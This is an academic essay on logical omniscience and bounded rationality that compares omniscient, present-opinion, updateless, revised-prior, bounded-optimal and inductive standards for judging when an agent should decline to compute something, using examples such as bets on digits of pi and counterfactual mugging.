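Elga and Rayo's theory surprisingly implies that the father can be logically competent. He respects the connection between the premises and the conclusion whenever he attends to them, but he takes care not to attend to them. Any fault lies in his choice of what to attend to, which they would also judge by its expected utility. If knowing would upset him and he could do nothing useful with the knowledge, he would be choosing rationally. Anyone who still thinks he has failed as a thinker must appeal to a norm outside their theory.

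Even the limited requirement can be too strict. Elga and Rayo credit Sinan Dogramaci with the case of a card player who gives the next card a probability of 4/52 of being an ace, 13/52 of being a heart, and 1/52 of being both. In their simple model she must immediately give "an ace or a heart" 16/52, although many people would need a moment to work that out. Ignorance of a subject can also prevent a short inference. Kubyshkina and Petrolo remark that William III could have told that "q or not q" is true if someone had shown him the formula, but he could not have begun the reasoning for a *q* about nuclear war, since he knew nothing about it.

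Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that the model still makes the person logically omniscient within each of her sets of probabilities. Each set is defined over ordinary possible worlds, in which everything that follows from a truth is also true. Suppose a logic student has in mind a few premises and the general rule that "B" is true whenever "A" and "if A then B" are both true. Then every statement she could reach by applying the rule, however many times, is true in all the worlds she considers possible, so according to the model she already knows it.

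One can avoid this result by denying that she ever has the premises and the rule in mind together, but then the model no longer guarantees that she can draw even the simplest conclusion. One can also say that she knows the rule in general but fails to see that a particular case falls under it. Bjerring and Tang find this hard to believe, given that she understands the premises.

Elga and Rayo could answer that the student does not attend to the later conclusions. Bjerring and Tang think this unlikely for the next conclusion in a series, which may be only slightly longer than the last one. This part of Bjerring and Tang's argument is weaker, since everyone loses track of a growing sentence at some length, and Elga and Rayo expect the details for real people to be too messy for a neat formula. But the objection does identify a kind of agent that Elga and Rayo's model has trouble with. The clearest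 case of declining to derive something is a student who knows the premises and a general rule but decides not to apply it, and the model cannot describe her as declining if it counts her as already knowing the conclusion.

A different approach counts the work a derivation takes. In *The problem of logical omniscience*, Estrup (2025) outlines a framework that models the effort an agent's inferences take as she carries out a task by a strategy she has chosen. Elga and Rayo mention a related proposal by Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring, which puts requirements on how a person's opinions change over time instead of on what they are at any one moment. One could require, for instance, that someone who considers a question for a minute reach any answer that is a few easy steps away. The father would break this rule if he considered the question that long, and the woman with her digit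 of pi would not. But he takes care not to consider it, so the rule would also have to cover when a person ought to start considering a question.

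## Which practical standard judges a decision not to think

Taking up a question is an action, and people judge actions by several standards. The same decision can meet one standard and fail another. "She should not compute this digit" may mean that an ideal reasoner would not compute it, that she expected at the time that computing it would not be worth the effort, that computing it went against a plan she had made, or that a well-designed reasoner would have spent its time on something else.

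### Five standards and three decisions

Three decisions bring out the differences.

- *The costly digit.* An agent wins 10 if she names the parity of a remote digit of pi and loses nothing if she is wrong. Computing the digit would cost her 6. The digit is in fact even.
- *The untrustworthy derivation.* She can take a bet that gains 6 if another digit is even and loses 10 if it is odd. She has time to derive the parity twice at no cost, but each attempt has an independent 40% chance of being wrong. She knows that she will believe the first answer completely and act on it. This digit is also even.
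- *The bargain.* Knowing a third digit would be worth $2 to her. There is a 1% chance that a predictor will later offer her the logical mugging, with $100 to pay if the digit is odd and $1,000 to gain if it is even. She cannot bind herself to pay until she hears the terms. This digit is odd.

One can judge what she does by any of five standards.

- *Omniscience*: she should do what she would do if she had the same information and knew everything that follows from it.
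- *Present opinions*: she should take whichever step, thinking or acting, has the highest expected utility by her opinions at that moment, counting the cost of thinking.
- *Earlier prior*: she should follow the policy with the highest expected utility by a prior she held before.
- *Revised prior*: she should follow the policy that is best by that earlier prior as she would now correct it. The open-minded agents of Macé and colleagues do this when they think of a new possibility.
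- *Best program*: she should do what the best program her hardware can run would do. This is bounded optimality, which Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose as the goal of artificial intelligence.

| Standard | The costly digit | The untrustworthy derivation | The bargain | Can she apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Say "even" at once | Take the bet at once | Use the digit and refuse to pay | No |
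| Present opinions | Guess | Don't derive and don't bet | Don't compute the digit | Roughly |
| Earlier prior | Guess | Derive twice and bet if both answers are "even" | Compute the digit and pay if asked | If she can keep to a plan |
| Revised prior | Guess, unless she has thought of a cheaper method | Derive twice and bet if both answers are "even", unless she has thought of a reason not to | Compute the digit and pay, unless she has thought of a reason not to | If she can tell what her prior should have been |
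| Best program | Guess, if the program will face bets on many digits | Derive twice and bet if both answers are "even" | Compute the digit, and pay if such offers are common enough | Rarely, though a designer sometimes can |

For the hard-to-compute digit, guessing is worth 5 and computing is worth 4, so guessing is the better choice by every standard except omniscience. An omniscient agent wouldn't compute the digit either, because she would already know it. People unintentionally apply the omniscient standard when they blame someone in hindsight for guessing "odd".

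In the second case, deriving is worth −0.2 by her present opinions, because she predicts that she will bet on the first answer. The policy of deriving twice and betting only if both answers are "even" is worth 0.28. By her present opinions, her gullibility is a fact to plan around, whereas by the earlier prior, giving in to it is a mistake. That criticism may be fair, but it is risky advice for someone who will begin the derivation and then believe the first answer, because she will do worse than if she had never started.

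In the bargain, her present opinions make staying ignorant of the digit worth $4.50 and computing it worth $2. Computing is worth less because she expects to refuse to pay if she learns that the digit is odd. An agent who will keep to the policy of paying can compute the digit and expect $6.50.

### What an omniscient agent would do

Russell and Subramanian call an agent perfectly rational if it always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. Such an agent may not know the weather, but it calculates everything instantly. Researchers in artificial intelligence often settled for a program that eventually finds what would have been the right action when it started. Russell and Subramanian's example is a chess program that chooses the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Someone who computes a digit that isn't worth computing makes the same mistake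 on a small scale. She gives the answer an omniscient agent would give, but on average ends up worse off than if she had guessed.

In some problems, no omniscient agent could choose well. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer 2023) describes one called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent can take a guaranteed ½, or an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the ½ on this very problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent always chooses the best option and knows everything that follows from its program. If it knows that it will take the ½, the other option is worth 1, so it takes that instead. If it knows that it will take the other option, that option is worth 0, so it takes the ½. Either way it does something other than what it knew it would do, which is impossible. A limited agent can take the ½ without this contradiction.

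### The agent's own opinions at the time

Present opinions give usable advice in all three cases. But the standard assumes that each step has a definite expected utility for the agent, and a limited reasoner's opinions may not provide one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that we cannot expect estimates made with limited computation to obey the laws of probability, since obeying them takes computation too. Suppose an agent gives probability 50% to "the digit is even" and 70% to a long arithmetical statement that is equivalent to it. The bet that gains 6 or loses 10 is worth −2 to her under the first description and 1.2 under the second, so whether she should take it depends on the wording. I. J. Good called such time-limited estimates "dynamic probabilities". According to *ARCHES*, many later theories, including that of Halpern and Pass,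 still have the agent assign ordinary probabilities to the results of unfinished computations.

This standard can also excuse an agent for not thinking when her reason for not thinking is a bad opinion. Suppose the prize is 10, computing the digit costs only 1, and the agent is superstitiously 95% sure that remote digits are odd. By her opinions, guessing odd is worth 9.5 and computing is worth 9, so she guesses. Over a long series of such bets, she would be right about half the time and average 5, when she could have averaged 9 by computing. Each guess was the best choice given her opinions, so the fault must lie in the opinions.

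One could try to repair the standard by asking which combination of thinking and acting would actually have been best, rather than which she expected to be best. Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's type II rationality this way. For the costly digit, however, the best combination is to say "even" without thinking, so she should do the same thing under the repaired standard as under omniscience. Russell and Subramanian also object that finding the best sequence of computations may take so much computation that no real program could be sure of doing it.

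### Which moment's ignorance counts

An agent who follows an earlier prior has to choose which one. In the bargain, any prior she held before she knew the digit leads to the same choice. In other cases the prior she picks can matter, because she has been ignorant of different things at different times and some of her early opinions were foolish.

Abram Demski raises this problem in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) with a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. The coin has gone against the agent, and she has paid the predictor $100. A week later he returns and asks for another $100, explaining that he is still using the same toss. He will do this every week forever. If the toss had gone the other way, he would have given her $10,000 for every week in which she would have paid.

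By her original prior, each payment is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 every week, so an agent who keeps to that prior never stops paying. After 100 weeks, she has paid $10,000 because of something that might have happened almost two years earlier. Demski suspects that many readers who would pay at first will come to feel foolish, and even more foolish if the predictor uses a digit of pi.

That feeling does not show that she should stop. The odds and terms have not changed since the first week, and Demski stipulates that she can afford the payments. If she was right to pay once, anyone who thinks she should stop has to explain what is different now.

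His other example is a stronger objection to using the earlier prior. In puzzles about updateless agents, the agent usually has a prior that fits the story, but a real agent has to learn what world she is in, so she must begin with a broad prior that includes some very strange possibilities. Suppose she began by giving probability one half to living among lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to update. She turns out to live on Earth, where the predictor makes his offer once. By the original prior, a policy of paying him gains ½ × $4,950, and a policy of refusing gains half of whatever the lizards would give her. If their reward is worth more than $4,950, then by that prior she should refuse him, even though she now knows that the lizards do not exist.

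Demski considers preventing this by requiring the agent to eventually act on everything she learns. For instance, she might always act on the opinions she held ten weeks earlier. In the repeated mugging, she would then pay ten times and stop. If the predictor tossed a new coin every week, she would keep paying, because ten weeks earlier she knew nothing about that week's toss. But the length of the delay is arbitrary, and she would lose a bargain if the predictor showed her the coin and waited eleven weeks before asking her to pay. Demski does not insist on the requirement and uses it mainly to show that an updateless agent can fail to learn.

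He also sketches a way to justify paying only some of the time. Suppose the agent has $500 and the predictor will ask five times. She treats the two possible results of the toss as two parties to a negotiation and chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of the two parties' final wealth.

| Payments | Wealth if the toss went against her | Wealth if it went the other way | Product |
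|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

Under this rule, she pays twice. But choosing the largest product is the same as maximizing the average logarithm of her wealth, so an ordinary updateless agent with a 50-50 prior would also pay exactly twice if she valued every doubling of her wealth equally. The sketch therefore supports abandoning the original prior less than it appears to.

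### Correcting the prior

Demski would rather the agent correct her prior than keep to it or simply update. Suppose that when she made her plan in the bargain, she did not consider that a predictor might cheat by choosing a digit he already knew was odd, and that this now occurs to her. If she thinks she should have expected nine in ten such offers to come from cheats, a policy of paying is worth 0.1 × $450 − 0.9 × $100 = −$45 per offer, so she should compute the digit for its other uses and refuse to pay. If she should have expected only half to come from cheats, paying is worth $175 per offer and she should still pay. The request for money is itself some evidence that she has met a cheat, but an open-minded agent does not update on it.

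Demski also considers an agent who is unsure what her prior ought to be. He imagines designers who have solved every problem in building an AI except which prior to give it. They want to use humanity's own prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates. If the AI treated both as equally likely to be right and never changed its mind, the result would be a catastrophe by the better candidate's standards. The designers would surely want it to find out which candidate was right and use that one. Demski thinks people are in a similar position with their own priors.

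An updateless agent can sometimes do this without correcting anything, because "find out which candidate is right and then follow it" is itself a policy, and it may look best under a prior that includes both candidates. The policy can look bad if, under one candidate, rewards depend on what the agent would do if the other were right. The lizards cause this problem because their reward depends on what she would do on Earth.

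A defender of the fixed prior can object that an agent who expects to revise her prior has a reason to bind herself to it now. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would want to stay as she was. An agent with a broad and ignorant prior might well rewrite herself, perhaps for the worse. His later work with Hsia and Rapoport sketched some positive results for updateless agents. Demski also denies that a reason must be good if it seems good according to the prior, but he grants that keeping to the prior is best if it is trustworthy.

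The weak point of the revised prior is the word "correct". If the correct prior is the one closest to the facts, it gave probability 1 to the way the coin actually landed, so correcting the prior amounts to updating, and the agent would refuse the first request. Demski accepts that he needs another test, and suggests that a toss counts as fair if the agent can naturally see it as one of a series that comes up heads about half the time and has no pattern she could exploit. This test also works for remote digits of pi, until she learns to compute them and could exploit the pattern. The question of which moment's ignorance counts then returns, because she has to decide whether the test refers to her abilities now or when she made the plan.

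Statisticians have studied a more limited version of the problem. No prior can include every possible truth from the start. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) examines how an agent can add hypotheses as she goes while keeping a guarantee that her beliefs will converge on the truth. Such a guarantee could help her recognize that there are no lizards, but it would not settle whether she should honour a bargain she would have made when she thought there might be.

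### The best program for the hardware

Russell and Subramanian move the question from the agent's choice to the program that makes it. They begin with a machine *M*, a utility function and a set of environments, each with a probability *p*(*E*). Running a program *l* on the machine in environment *E* produces a history with some utility *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*). A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the machine can run has a higher value of

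Σ *p*(*E*) × *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*).

A real agent can meet this standard because the comparison includes only programs that its machine can run. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Some of them play legal chess, and at least one of those would do best on average in tournaments against human grandmasters, though nobody knows which.

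Russell and Subramanian can identify the best program in simpler settings. In one, an agent has a fixed list of procedures, each with a known quality and running time, and each second used lowers the value of the result by the same amount. The best program runs only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its running time. In the digit example, that procedure is guessing. If the agent doesn't know how long it has, it can run the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, then four, and so on, and use the best answer it has when time runs out. In the settings they study, a machine four times as fast that does this will do at least as well as the original machine running a program designed for the actual deadline.

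The verdict on a choice depends on which other situations are in the set. Suppose a program will face a long series of bets like the costly digit, almost all about remote digits but a few about the first digit of pi, which is 3. The program could check for these easy bets at a cost of 0.01 per bet, and each one it found would be worth 10 instead of 5. If one bet in 100 is easy, the check adds an average of 0.05 per bet, well above its cost. If one in 1,000 is easy, the check adds only 0.005, less than its cost, so the best program leaves it out. That program will sometimes guess whether 3 is odd or even, which looks absurd in isolation, but it will do better overall than a program that checks.

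At the other extreme, suppose the set contains only the bet the agent faces now. The best program then prints "even". The digit is the same in every environment, so the probabilities of the environments cannot represent doubt about it. To get sensible advice from bounded optimality, one has to include bets on many different digits, and the definition does not specify which ones.

The definition also doesn't specify whose utility the program should serve. Doyle notes that an artificial agent's preferences may differ from those of its designer and its users. For example, leaving a digit uncomputed may please a designer who pays for the electricity but disappoint the user who would have won the prize.

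Russell and Subramanian compare their approach to the shift in moral philosophy from judging single acts to judging general rules. Critics of judging by rules ask why anyone should follow a good rule when she can see that breaking it would be better. The objection has less force here, because an agent usually can't see that her program is about to choose badly without doing the computation it leaves out. If somebody tells her that the digit is 3, a good program will use the information. But the approach gives little help to the agent with the untrustworthy derivation. Her gullibility is part of her program, not her hardware, so the best program would not have it, but she has to decide tonight with the program she has.

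Judging whole programs can also show why a limitation is sometimes useful. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's 1985 theorem about the repeated game in which reasoning backwards from the last round destroys cooperation. If the players are machines with not too many internal states relative to the number of rounds, they have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

### Judging an agent by its record

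Since the best program is so hard to find, Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard that a general method can meet. They consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions and learns from the results. In each round it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent also has a set of hypotheses to consider, such as all those a computer can evaluate within some time limit. Each hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a promised reward in every round. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* meets two conditions.

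- *No overestimation*: in the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- *Coverage*: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. In those tests, the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round the agent can either take a guaranteed payment *x*, which varies between rounds, or bet on a new, remote binary digit of pi and receive its value. The hypothesis "take *x*" promises *x*, and taking the payment always yields *x*, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis and must eventually estimate at least *x*. Another hypothesis, "bet on the digit", promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, betting earns about 0.5 per test, so the agent must eventually estimate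 at least 0.49. The same holds for every figure below ½. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn at least the larger of *x* and ½ on average. It can do this only by betting when *x* is below ½ and taking the payment when *x* is above ½, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The argument does not require the agent to know the digits or have coherent probabilities for them.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to its wealth, and the highest bidder determines the agent's action. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that predict too much go broke. Small allowances give every hypothesis further chances to be right. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and they prove that the same amount is not enough in general.

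They also prove that if the agent can easily identify an option that guarantees some reward, it will earn at least that much on average in the long run. It therefore learns to take the certain ½ in the Simplified Adversarial Offer and to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Two such agents playing each other can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each considers only its reward in the present round. But they can also settle into nearly any other pattern that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself, so the theory does not predict cooperation.

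Repetition changes the verdict on bad opinions, because an agent can't keep overestimating forever and still meet both conditions. The superstitious agent who expects 9.5 from each guess and gets 5 would be overestimating, and so would the agent who keeps believing her untrustworthy derivation. But repetition gives an agent no reason to leave a digit uncomputed today to protect a bargain tomorrow, since the criterion doesn't count how a choice affects later rounds. When the predictor asks for $100, refusing reliably pays more in that round, so the agent should learn to refuse.

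The theory gives very little guidance on any single choice, because its guarantees hold only in the limit. An agent that meets both conditions would still meet them if its first million choices were replaced with foolish ones. Oesterheld and colleagues write that a rational agent has to learn to bet on remote binary digits at even odds but need not do so from the start. They say that no theory could specify how best to use ten hours on a given computer for an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Savage's bettor, who is offered a single bet on one digit of pi, can use the theory only by treating her bet as part of a longer series. She then has to decide whether it belongs with other bets on pi, other hard sums, or other offers from strangers who may already know the answer.
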